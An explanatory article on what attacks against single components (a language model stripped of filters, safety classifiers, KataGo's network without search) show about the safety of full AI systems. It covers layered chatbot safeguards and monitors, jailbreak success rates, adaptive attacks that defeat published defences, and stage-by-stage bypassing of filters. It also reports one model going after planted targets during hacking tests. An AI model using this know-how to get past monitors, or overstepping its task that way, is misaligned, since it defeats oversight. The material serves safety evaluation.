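# Attacking parts of an AI system as evidence about the safety of the whole

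## What a deployed AI system consists of, and what it means to attack one part

An AI system in public use usually consists of a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, and much other software around it. A company that runs a chatbot checks who is asking, scans both the question and the language model's answer, and keeps records that let it close an account later. Security researchers often attack one of these parts on its own. They take a language model without its filters, or a game-playing network without the search that normally accompanies it, find inputs that make it fail, and then draw conclusions about the safety of the whole system. Whether those conclusions are justified depends on how the parts fit together and on exactly what the researchers tested.

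### One request, followed through a chatbot

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because the company has described the model's safeguards in some detail. Suppose a user asks it to find a security flaw in server software and write a short program proving that an intruder could use the flaw. Both people who defend computer networks and people who break into them have good reasons to ask for this.

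Each request comes from an account, which strongly affects how the system responds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it rates as higher risk and fewer from security professionals it has vetted. On a test that asked for working demonstrations of software flaws, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks without special access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access programme for vetted defenders.

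The next part is the filter, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that sits outside the main model and blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Some chatbots have one filter for questions and another for answers. OpenAI runs a two-stage monitor over both. A fast classifier checks only whether a message touches on cybersecurity or on dangerous biology and chemistry. If it does, a slower model classifies the content more specifically, and the monitor blocks any reply in a high-risk class.

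The main model has its own defences. OpenAI has trained Astra to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. For higher-risk uses, classifiers also monitor the numerical activity inside the network while Astra is writing. If the pattern resembles the activity that precedes harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user until a second check is complete.

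Astra also needs tools, because our user's request requires it to run code. A model's scaffolding is the software that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated steps. Scaffolding can also include checks. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside a sealed-off area of the computer and can block them. Another monitor reads Astra's written reasoning and its actions for signs that it is going beyond what the user asked, and can pause or end the session. This monitor runs while Astra works, and OpenAI concedes that harm can occur before it steps in. Afterwards, accounts that cross a risk threshold go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, who may restrict or ban them.

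The layers that apply to a request depend on the interface it comes through. OpenAI does not run the monitor mentioned last on Chat Completions, one of its interfaces for programmers, because the model cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. For some requests through a newer interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot link those requests into one conversation or stop the conversation. "GPT-6 Astra" therefore refers to several slightly different systems, and testing one does not necessarily test the others.

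A Go program likewise combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search procedure that plays out many continuations before the program chooses a move. In a car, an object detector finds signs, vehicles and pedestrians in each camera image, and other software tracks them from one image to the next and decides whether to brake.

### Model, product and system

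*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025) distinguishes between models, products and systems. A *model* is a neural network trained to perform some behaviour. A *product* is an application that puts a model to some use, through a screen or a programming interface. A *system* is the product in its surroundings, including the monitoring, the engineers, the users and anything else that affects the outcome. A product can be little more than its model, as when customers call a video model directly, or very different from it, as with a financial analysis agent built on a reasoning model.

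Wang and colleagues give two reasons for looking at whole systems. The first is that building a model into a system can add danger. A model that is harmless in conversation may do damage once it can execute code or make payments, and saving a password in a browser is safe on a personal computer but unsafe on a public one. The second is that a system's operator has defences that no model has by itself, such as banning users and patching weaknesses after someone finds them. If a small share of users sends most of the harmful requests, banning those users prevents much of the harm even where the model's refusals fail. They accept that this reasoning does not cover harms so grave that a single answer matters. Their position paper argues that system-level defences ought to help but does not measure how much they do.

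A second way to divide a deployed system shows who controls each part. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a commercial language-model service into five layers: the supply and customisation of the model, the servers that run it, the interface that authenticates and bills customers, the assembly of the prompt from instructions, documents and tool results, and the use of the output. The provider operates the first three layers, and a separate company that built the application often operates the fourth. Of the 120 studies of attacks and defences that the paper classifies, only seven span more than one layer and none examines how protections at different layers work in combination, so researchers know far more about individual layers than about the whole system.

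A *component* is one working part of an AI system, such as a neural network, a filter or an object detector. The *full system* is everything between a user's input and its effect in the version people use. For the request above, that includes the account check, the two-stage monitor, Astra, the command reviewer and any employee who could freeze the account in time. This definition is narrower than that of Wang and colleagues, who also include the users and the world around them.

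### The vocabulary of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology written for the US standards agency NIST, defines *red teaming* as a structured effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. For instance, OpenAI had four private firms search for jailbreaks before it released Astra. Red teaming can prove that a flaw exists, which takes only one successful attack, or measure how often attacks succeed, which takes far more care.

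A *stripped-down test* is a test of a component with some or all of the surrounding system removed. OpenAI ran one after its agents broke into another company's computers during a hacking test. It gave models the hardest tasks from that test, planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure, and set the safeguards to observe but not block. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after the planted targets in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none. The company added that the figures describe behaviour without cyber safeguards, "not normal production use."

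*Ablation* means removing or disabling one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office work with and without a written policy that told them when to ask the user's permission. GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. For Astra, the figures were 3.4% and 3.0%. The policy prevented more than half of Sol's failures but hardly any of Astra's, so how much a part contributes depends on the rest of the system.

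A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker wants and knows, and what access and resources they have. One example is a person with a free account and no technical training who wants a convincing phishing email and will give up after an afternoon. Another is a state agency with a stolen copy of the model. A safeguard that is ample against the first attacker may be useless against the second, so a report that someone "broke" a system conveys little unless it states the threat model.

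Access varies more between studies than anything else on that list. *White-box access* is access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internals; anyone who downloads an openly published model has it. *Black-box access* is access only to inputs and outputs, which is what an ordinary chatbot user has. Many arrangements fall between the two. The firms that tested Astra could not see its weights, but OpenAI let them see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, which ordinary users cannot see. White-box attacks rest on strong assumptions, but Vassilev and colleagues give the main reason for studying them, which is that they expose a system to the worst-case adversary.

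An *adaptive attack* is designed against the defences that are in place, rather than reused from an undefended target. For example, if a filter catches strings of gibberish, an attacker who knows this will write fluent sentences. Zhou and colleagues recount a study in which Nasr and colleagues bypassed all twelve published defences they tried, with success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. Adaptive testing is still uncommon. Among 20 defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, Zhou and colleagues found a full adaptive evaluation for five.

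Researchers usually measure attacks by the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wants, under a stated definition of failure. If 30 of 100 jailbreak attempts draw out forbidden instructions, the rate is 30%. But researchers disagree about what counts as one attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates generally give the share of harmful *goals* that an attacker achieves, and that some studies allow hundreds of tries per goal. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try therefore has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

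They showed the effect on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model that had ranked among the safest in an earlier comparison. They used no jailbreak and asked the model each of 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times at a very random sampling setting. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. Not all of these were clearly safety failures, since the questions included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Interpreting a success rate therefore requires knowing the number of tries and the definition of failure, and both must match before two rates can be compared.

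### Why researchers test parts

The most obvious reason is that attacking a whole system takes a lot of engineering and computing. To test an agent realistically, researchers have to build websites, virtual machines and simulated network traffic for it to act on, which Wang and colleagues describe as a huge engineering effort compared with sending text to a model. Even a system's owner needs a lot of computing to attack it thoroughly. One portion of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks against Astra and its safeguards took an estimated 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip, not counting the computing used by the models that did the attacking.

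A public product also changes while people study it. Its operator patches weaknesses, bans accounts that behave like attackers and withdraws features. For example, after researchers used one kind of numerical output to recover part of several commercial models, providers restricted that output. A downloaded model doesn't change, so a second team can repeat the first team's experiment later.

Outsiders often have no choice, since they cannot install a new defence inside someone else's service. Zhou and colleagues found that 45 of 70 attack and measurement studies (64.3%) included a service in commercial use, but only 15 of 50 defence studies (30%) did, probably because an attacker needs only an account. Attackers who want more access than an account provides often develop an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one. An attack is said to *transfer* if it succeeds on a target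 other than the one it was developed against. In an influential early case, strings of characters that researchers had optimised on open models worked on GPT-3.5 for 86.6% of requests and on GPT-4 for 46.9%.

Some researchers test parts to learn causes, because a failed attack on a full system does not by itself show which layer stopped it. Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards separately as well as together, because a strong safeguard may hide a weak one, and because two safeguards that catch and miss exactly the same requests may be no better than one. OpenAI runs many of its safety evaluations on the bare model to make sure that the model's own behaviour is good enough before other safeguards are added.

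### Three conclusions from a broken part

Researchers might switch off a chatbot's filters and find a jailbreak that makes the language model give forbidden instructions. People draw three different conclusions from such results, often without saying which they mean, and each is justified only under its own conditions.

One is that *this attack breaks the whole*, so anyone who types the same words into the public chatbot will get the same instructions. For driving, Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. The corresponding conclusion is that a car on the road would misread a stop sign with those stickers.

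A more cautious reader may accept that the filters would catch this jailbreak and still conclude that *some attack breaks the whole*. This reader reasons that the model still has the weakness, so a patient attacker will eventually find a wording that exploits it and also gets past the filters.

The remaining conclusion is that *the whole depends on its other layers*. This means that, for requests like this one, the model's own refusals do not provide the protection, so any safety the chatbot has must come from its filters, account checks and monitoring. That safety would disappear if those layers failed or if someone obtained the model without them. The conclusion does not imply that anyone will break the public chatbot.

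## When a failure of one part implies a failure of the whole

Suppose researchers have an attack that makes a component fail some share of the time, and they want to know how often it would make the full system fail. Call the attack a, the component f and the system S. R_f(a) is the probability that the attack succeeds against the component, and R_S(a) is the probability that it succeeds against the system. Both are probabilities because language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work on the next try. The two rates can be compared only if "success" means the same harm in both cases.

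### What the other parts do with the output

The simplest arrangement has no checks. A company that sells direct access to a video model delivers whatever the model produces, so R_S(a) = R_f(a), and an attack that breaks the model breaks the product. This requires the test and the product to use the same model version, hidden instructions and degree of randomness. Even then, the equality holds for rates, not for each answer. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) reran 700 prompts with the randomness switched off, and 6.3% of the answers still changed, because the rounding in the computer's arithmetic depends on which requests it processes together.

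When a chatbot has filters, a jailbreak that works on the model may still fail on the chatbot. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write a typical chatbot as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the user's prompt. An attack succeeds only if the prompt passes the inner filter, the answer passes the outer one, and the answer is harmful. Every success against this system is also a success against the model, so R_S(a) ≤ R_f(a) for every attack. The two rates are related by R_S(a) = R_f(a) × q(a), where q(a) is the share of the model's failures that get past the filters. If a jailbreak works on the model 80% of the time and the filters stop 95% of those failures, it works on the chatbot 4% of the time. The filters account for that whole drop, so a low q(a) shows that the system depends on them. The model's rate is therefore the maximum possible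 rate for the system under that attack, but it doesn't set a minimum, since q(a) can be zero.

The inequality fails if the added layer does more than block. A filter that rewrites prompts, or a safety instruction inserted before them, changes what the model receives, so the model may produce something it would not have produced alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed observed such an interaction when they put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and sent it 100 benign prompts. When they tested the safeguards one at a time, at least one refused 60 of the prompts. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the seven safeguards altered the prompt or its surroundings instead of only passing or blocking it. The extra failures were harmless refusals, but the same kind of interaction could also let a harmful answer through.

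Other layers, such as a Go program's search or a car's tracking software, correct mistakes. They usually lower the attack success rate, because many good estimates outweigh one bad one, but not always. If a layer takes a majority vote among three independent estimates, each wrong with probability p, the vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 10%, the vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but if an attack raises p to 70%, the vote is wrong 78.4% of the time, more often than a single estimate. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards runs the model on several copies of the prompt with some characters changed, then takes a vote. It cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 65%, but did not reduce it on Llama 2, a model with stronger refusal training, when the versions with and without the safeguard received identical prompts.

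Estimates from the same network also tend to be wrong together. A Go program with unlimited computing power could play every continuation to the end and ignore its network, but with limited computing power it relies on the network's estimates for some positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that still won 72% of games when the program used ten million search steps per move.

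If the system gives the component new inputs or new powers to act, the component's failure rate and the system's failure rate do not bound each other. In an example from the red-teaming roadmap by Wang and colleagues, a model may safely create and save a sensitive image, and an email tool has many safe uses, but an agent with both can send the image to someone who should not have it. The model alone has a zero rate of this failure because it cannot send anything. Attackers also gain new routes, such as instructions hidden in a web page that the agent reads. Tools can also lower the failure rate. A model that accepts a false claim in a prompt may reject it once it can look up the facts.

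Most products combine several of these arrangements. A programming agent has tools, which may raise its risk, and filters, which lower it, so the attack success rate for the bare chat model could be higher or lower than the agent's. To find an upper bound, researchers have to attack the agent with its tools in place and its filters off.

### The tested attack and the best attack

So far the attack has been fixed, but a real attacker can choose which attack to use. Let W_f be the highest value of R_f(a) over all the attacks that the threat model allows, and W_S the highest value of R_S(a) over the same attacks. If the other layers only block, W_S ≤ W_f, because the best attack on the system does at least as well against the component alone, and no allowed attack on the component exceeds W_f.

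This would be a useful guarantee if anyone knew W_f. Researchers know only the highest success rate among the attacks they tried, which is at most W_f and may be far below it. Since W_S is also at most W_f, the measured rate could be higher or lower than W_S. For example, the attacks tested might each work on the model no more than 2% of the time, while an untested attack works 20% of the time on the filtered product.

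Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment is an example. Their first attack, a genetic search, surrounded a harmful request with stock sentences, kept the combinations that worked best and recombined them over 30 generations. It succeeded in 74% of attempts against Vicuna alone and in 3% when a guard model, a separate classifier, screened the prompts and answers. In the second attack, a language model rewrote its own prompts, using about a thirtieth of the search budget. This attack got past the guard 19% of the time, so anyone who had taken 3% as the guard's worst case would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of six.

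The second attack also succeeded far less often than the first over the whole experiment, so a team that ranked attacks by overall success would have picked the one that did worse against the guard. As an invented example, suppose gibberish works on a model 90% of the time and a fluent story works 40% of the time. If a filter then blocks all the gibberish and a quarter of the stories, gibberish never works on the full system, but stories work 30% of the time. Researchers who try only the attack that worked best on the model would report a rate of zero for the product and miss the attack that still works. Real filters can be this selective. One filter in the Vicuna experiment, which looks for improbable strings of text, blocked all 100 prompts that ended in an optimised suffix and none of 100 fluent ones.

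An attack shows that the whole system can be broken if it defeats one component and gets past every other layer in the same attempt. Breaking the component alone does not show this. If one attack on the whole system fails, another may still succeed. The direct way to look for a successful attack is to target the full system or a close copy of it.

### Successes, failures and what they bound

A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst case. If an attack works in 30 of 100 tries, the worst-case success rate against that target is at least about 30%, though with so few tries the attack's true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 40%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues use a related measure for games, *exploitability*, which is how much the most effective opponent against a program gains beyond the result of perfect play. No one can compute exploitability for Go, but any opponent that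 beats the program gives a lower bound on it.

The bound applies to the exact configuration that the researchers attacked: that version, those settings, those layers, and the access and number of tries they had. It does not carry over to the same model with a filter added, but a bound measured with blocking layers in place does carry over to the model without them, since an attack that gets through the whole system 5% of the time must work on the model inside at least 5% of the time.

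Averages over many attacks are a poor guide to the worst case. In the roadmap, Wang and colleagues imagine a red team that tries one brilliant jailbreak, succeeds and stops, which gives a success rate of 100%. If the team also tries 99 jailbreaks that fail, the rate is 1%. The model is equally weak in both cases, so the lower bound should come from the attack that worked.

A run of failed attacks gives only a loose upper bound on the success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence, known as the *rule of three*. After 300 failed jailbreaks, a success rate of 1% remains plausible, and if a service then received 100,000 similar attempts in a month, about 1,000 could work.

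Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when no patient in a trial shows a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that zero observed events do not show that a drug is free of the effect, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Thoroughness also matters in AI tests, because automatic graders miss some harmful answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed had one person check 618 answers, most of them difficult to judge. The person counted 494 successful attacks, while the automatic graders counted 402.

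The rule also assumes that the tries are independent and resemble future attacks. Ten repetitions of each of 30 prompts may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tries, in which case the failure rate could still be as high as 10%. Deliberate attackers violate the assumptions more seriously because they don't pick attacks at random from the tester's list. The figure 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate for the mixture of attacks in the test, not on W_S.

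### Three layers in a row

Testers often know how each layer performs but not how the layers perform together. For example, testers might run the same 1,000 attacks separately against a chatbot's model, input filter and output filter. 30% of the attacks succeed against the model, and 10% get through the input filter. The testers give the output filter the harmful answer that each attack is meant to produce, and it lets 10% of those answers through. They can't tell from these rates alone how many of the 1,000 attacks would get through all three.

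The usual way to estimate an attack's chance of success is to multiply the layers' miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this product is the chance of success if the layers fail independently. Here it is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003, or three attacks out of 1,000.

But suppose the two filters miss the same 100 attacks, and the model fails on all of them. Then 100 attacks, or 10%, get through, 33 times the first estimate. If the filters instead miss two sets of 100 with no attacks in common, nothing gets through. The separate rates are 30%, 10% and 10% in every case, so testers cannot use them to determine which case they are in.

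In general, if n layers let through shares p_1, …, p_n of the same attacks, the share that passes all of them lies between two limits:

max(0, p_1 + … + p_n − (n − 1)) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(p_1, …, p_n)

The upper limit holds because an attack that passes every layer has to pass the strictest one. The lower limit is the share of attacks that would get through if no two layers blocked the same attack. It is above zero only when the layers are so weak that the shares they block add up to less than 100%. For example, three layers that let through 90%, 80% and 70% of attacks block 10%, 20% and 30%, so together they block at most 60% and let through at least 40%.

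Testers can multiply the layers' pass rates without assuming independence if they test each layer only on the attacks that got past the one before. If 10% of attacks pass the input filter, 60% of those work on the model, and half of the resulting answers pass the output filter, then exactly 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 3%, of attacks get past all three layers.

For two layers, the departure from independence can be written as a correlation. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, the joint rate is

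p_1p_2 + ρ√(p_1(1 − p_1)p_2(1 − p_2))

and multiplication is the special case where ρ is zero. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how closely real layers follow the multiplication rule. The layers were checks on the actions of AI agents: a set of 174 text-matching rules, and four language models that each judged whether an action was safe. The test included 560 actions that the checks ought to have blocked. Two of the judges missed 10.5% each, so independence predicts that both would miss 1.1%. In fact both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The rules and one of these judges, by contrast, missed 1.3% together, close to the prediction of 1.4%. If the two filters in the chatbot example were as correlated as the two judges, they would jointly miss 4.9% of attacks instead of 1%.

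Mixing different kinds of check therefore seems to help, but a check can be independent of the others and still be weak. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-computing actions that they were not written for. Improving one layer's score also does not always improve the whole system. Yang added rules that cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. All of these figures come from a fixed list of actions, and Yang warns that they do not describe the worst case.

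All the limits above also assume that every layer faces the same attacks. But researchers often attack each safeguard separately, with prompts optimised against it. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this for the six safeguards other than the guard model, with success rates from 65% to 75%. Multiplying the six rates gives a predicted success rate of about 14% against all six together. A more careful estimate is the share of harmful requests on which all six safeguards failed when attacked separately, which was 47%. Attacks on all six together succeeded 57% of the time. On Llama 2, the more careful estimate was 1.3% and the measured rate was 6.3%.

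One likely reason for the gap is chance in the attack's search. Two runs of the same attack succeed on partly different requests, so a request that resists one of six runs by chance counts as protected even though another run might have succeeded. The gap may be a different size for better defences, since several of these safeguards let almost every optimised prompt through. With the guard model included, the prediction was 1.7% and the result was 2.3%, which are too close to tell apart.

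### Lessons from accidents, and their limits against attackers

Engineers met these problems in aircraft, power stations and hospitals long before chatbots existed. Nancy Leveson, who teaches aeronautics at MIT, holds that safety is a property of whole systems, not of their components. The trade magazine Control quotes her as calling it "an emergent property that arises when components interact within a larger context." Her *STPA Handbook* presents a method of hazard analysis that covers accidents in which no component fails and the harm comes from how the parts interact. Even a protective layer can cause failures. In flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the program that managed the two versions, while the control software itself worked.

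This view carries over to attackers fairly well. Leveson's talk *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* includes intentional losses in the definition of safety, and the argument does not depend on failures being random. An attacker who gets an agent to email a private image exploits an interaction between parts that each work as designed. But this view does not justify dismissing a broken component, because if nothing checks a model's output, a failure of the model is also a failure of the system.

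The most familiar picture of layered protection is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *Human error* (2000) compares each defence to a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes are mistakes by the people operating the system. Others are *latent conditions*, weaknesses that designers and managers built in and may lie dormant for years. The idea of latent conditions applies well to AI systems. If a company trains its model and its filter on similar data, both may have the same blind spot long before an attacker finds it.

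The Swiss cheese model is less apt in its treatment of chance. Perneger (2005) points out in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that the model directs attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. An attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through. If each independent try has a 0.3% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 tries has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Holes in software also tend to remain until the operator patches them. If one attack in 1,000 reliably passes every layer, random testing gives a success rate of 0.1%, but an attacker who has found that attack can use it every time.

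Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when one event disables several protections at once. *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US health agency AHRQ, gives an example from surgery. Hospitals have several checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient, including labels on X-rays, a meeting between surgeon and patient, and a mark on the skin. In an emergency, rushing can cause all of them to fail. Using separate design teams doesn't reliably prevent common-cause failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also reports that the errors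 of different AI models become more correlated as the models become more capable.

The concept of common-cause failure applies best to attackers, because the attacker can be the common cause. Alotaibi and Ahmed trace this idea to earlier work by Littlewood and Strigini on computer security. In an accident, the correlation between two layers' failures depends on the conditions the layers share, and engineers can try to estimate it from past failures. An attacker can search for inputs that both layers miss, so a correlation measured on one set of attacks may not hold for the next.

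Layers are still useful. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that very high safety usually requires several protections, because no single technique is reliable enough. A second layer reduces risk whenever it stops anything that the first lets through, and an attacker who has to get one prompt past several layers has fewer prompts to choose from. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also recommends defence in depth for general-purpose AI, but says it is unlikely to be enough alone because the approach focuses on preventing accidents.

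The protection that layers give against a deliberate attacker also depends on what the attacker can learn from each failure. In the chatbot example, with independent layers, an attacker who changes the whole prompt at random after each refusal needs about 333 tries on average. If the attacker can instead tell which layer caused the refusal, and can solve one layer at a time without undoing earlier work, the average falls to about 23 tries, with 3.3 for the model and 10 for each filter. McKenzie and colleagues, whose work Alotaibi and Ahmed cite, defeated a set of safeguards this way, one stage after another.

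## A game-playing network without its search

Go programs make it unusually easy to compare a part with the whole. In KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, one setting controls how much the program searches before it moves. Researchers can run the same attack against the bare network, which plays without search, against the network with a little search, and against the program at tournament strength. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues tested two attacks this way. Each beat the bare network in more than 99% of games. A little search stopped one attack completely, but the other still won most of its games when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat the best human players.

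In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures stones by surrounding them and wins by controlling more of the board. Either player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's network has two outputs that matter during play. The *policy head* gives each legal move a probability, which is an estimate of how likely a strong player is to choose it. The *value head* estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo plays "without search" when it chooses moves using only the policy head.

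Normally it also runs Monte Carlo tree search. The program starts from the current position and follows a line of play, move by move, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, the program adds it to a growing tree, and the process starts again from the top. At each branch the program follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

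V(c) is the average of the value head's estimates for the positions examined so far after move c, and π(c) is the policy head's probability for c. N is the number of positions examined from this branch onwards, n(c) is the number examined after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that have a high probability but have barely been examined. If α is 1 and N is 17, the second term is 0.2 both for a move with a probability of 50% and nine positions already examined and for a move with a probability of 5% and none examined. The search therefore still reaches moves with a low probability, but late.

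On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side. If a line of play reaches the end of the game, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. After searching, it usually plays the move it has explored most.

Researchers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move, so one visit means no search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search and better than any human with about 128 visits or more. In a Reddit discussion started by xutw21, KataGo's creator, David Wu, said serious competitions usually involve visits in the high millions or tens of millions. Some KataGo accounts on KGS, an online Go server, play without search, so an attack on the network alone is also an attack on the full system their opponents face.

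### Training an opponent for one victim

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat KataGo, the *victim*. On the board, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training and play, it could also submit any position to KataGo's network and use the output, but it could not read the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the victim has this level of access, which is more than black-box and less than white-box. The victim was frozen, so it did not learn from its losses.

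KataGo learned by playing against copies of itself, whereas the adversary played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own turns. The adversary also searched, usually with 600 visits per move. Its search tree used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This prediction had two versions. The faster one draws KataGo's reply from the policy head, which is accurate if KataGo is not searching but underestimates KataGo if it is. The slower one runs KataGo's whole search each time the tree needs a reply, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

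The adversary's network started with random weights, so it would have lost every game against a strong opponent and had little to learn from. The team therefore first trained it against an early version of KataGo and switched to a stronger version each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold.

Wang and colleagues looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to ordinary amateurs, even though KataGo beats strong humans. A win over KataGo alone would not count as an attack, because a team could get one by training a better Go player. Both of their adversaries met these conditions. The second played over 2,300 games on KGS in a month and earned a beginner's ranking.

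### The passing attack

The first adversary claimed one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules for these games, an empty region counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. Because of the scattered stones, almost none of KataGo's territory counted, and the adversary won with the points from its corner.

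The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took about 20 days on a single V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After KataGo's final move, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when KataGo was one move from losing by about 86.

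Early abstracts claimed that the attack also worked against search. The one that xutw21 posted to Reddit gave a win rate above 50% when KataGo used "enough search to be near-superhuman", which in practice meant 64 visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a workshop abstract by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, put the figure above 80%, although the abstract on another page for the same work gives 50%.

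### The dispute of 2022

The paper drew objections within days. The one most relevant to stripped-down tests came from an anonymous commenter on Reddit. The comment has since disappeared, but Adam Gleave, one of the paper's authors, quoted it in a reply. The commenter argued that breaking a component in isolation does not justify conclusions about "dramatically different systems", and that a failure is not a meaningful result if it appears only "after removing all the failsafes" and in conditions unlike those the program trained for. KataGo's policy head suggests moves for the search to check, so beating it alone does not show that the whole program is vulnerable.

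Gleave called this "a fair criticism" in xutw21's thread and said the team wanted to attack KataGo with more search. But Gleave also argued that the result is a warning about programs that don't use search, such as AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. Gleave added that even KataGo may need a great deal of search to overcome its network's errors if they are systematic in certain positions. A program can rarely search to the end of a game, so it has to rely on the value head's estimates at the edge of its tree. Gleave described this second argument as an intuition and an open empirical question, and the passing attack had not tested it.

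Elsewhere in xutw21's thread, Gleave doubted that the bare network was weak only because KataGo had not trained to win without search. KataGo's policy head learns to predict the moves that the search chooses, so training compresses the results of search into the network, and the bare network should resemble an earlier version of KataGo playing with search. Gleave conceded that the attack faltered against the latest networks at 128 or more visits.

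Another commenter replied that a network trained this way might still fail without search. Suppose that during training, search explores a line of play that allows the passing trick, finds the refutation and discards the line. The line never appears in a game, so the network never gets an example of how to refute it. It doesn't need one as long as search can find the refutation again. If this is right, we should expect the network to lose without search, because it is being used outside the conditions it was trained in. Gleave's argument is plausible for positions that come up often in training, but the commenter was talking about positions that search keeps out of the training games.

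Much of the argument concerned scoring. When people finish a game of Go, they agree on which stones are *dead*, meaning that their owner could not save them, and remove those stones before counting. By that standard KataGo had won the published games easily. Hecate He (2022), reporting for the news site Synced, noted the critics' point that the adversary's tactic would lose heavily under more common rules. Wang and colleagues had used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which generally leave dead stones on the board unless a player has captured them, so that computers can score games automatically.

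Gleave replied that KataGo receives the rules as an input and had trained under rules of this kind. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who was not yet on the team, pointed out that KataGo's training rules did not require it to capture enemy stones inside "pass-alive" territory. He suspected that the attack exploited a difference between the training and test rules. But this exemption covers only territory that would survive even if its owner passed on every turn, and KataGo's territory in these games did not qualify. KataGo would also have lost these games under its training rules. Pelrine accepted that the attack did more than exploit the rules, and he later joined the team. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a critic who had made the same objection withdrew it.

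The network had therefore made a real mistake under rules it had trained on. The scoring objection still limits what the mistake means for users, because the reported win rates come from games scored under rules that few people play by, and the attack would not have beaten KataGo under human rules.

Wu thought the research was good overall but disliked the phrase "near-superhuman". In xutw21's thread, Wu wrote that 64 visits might be just enough to match the best humans in familiar positions, and that unfamiliar positions require more. Wu also gave the authors some support by pointing out that players already knew of a complicated opening, Mi Yuting's flying dagger, that several superhuman programs misjudged because they had not explored it enough in training. KataGo handled it only because its developers had added examples by hand.

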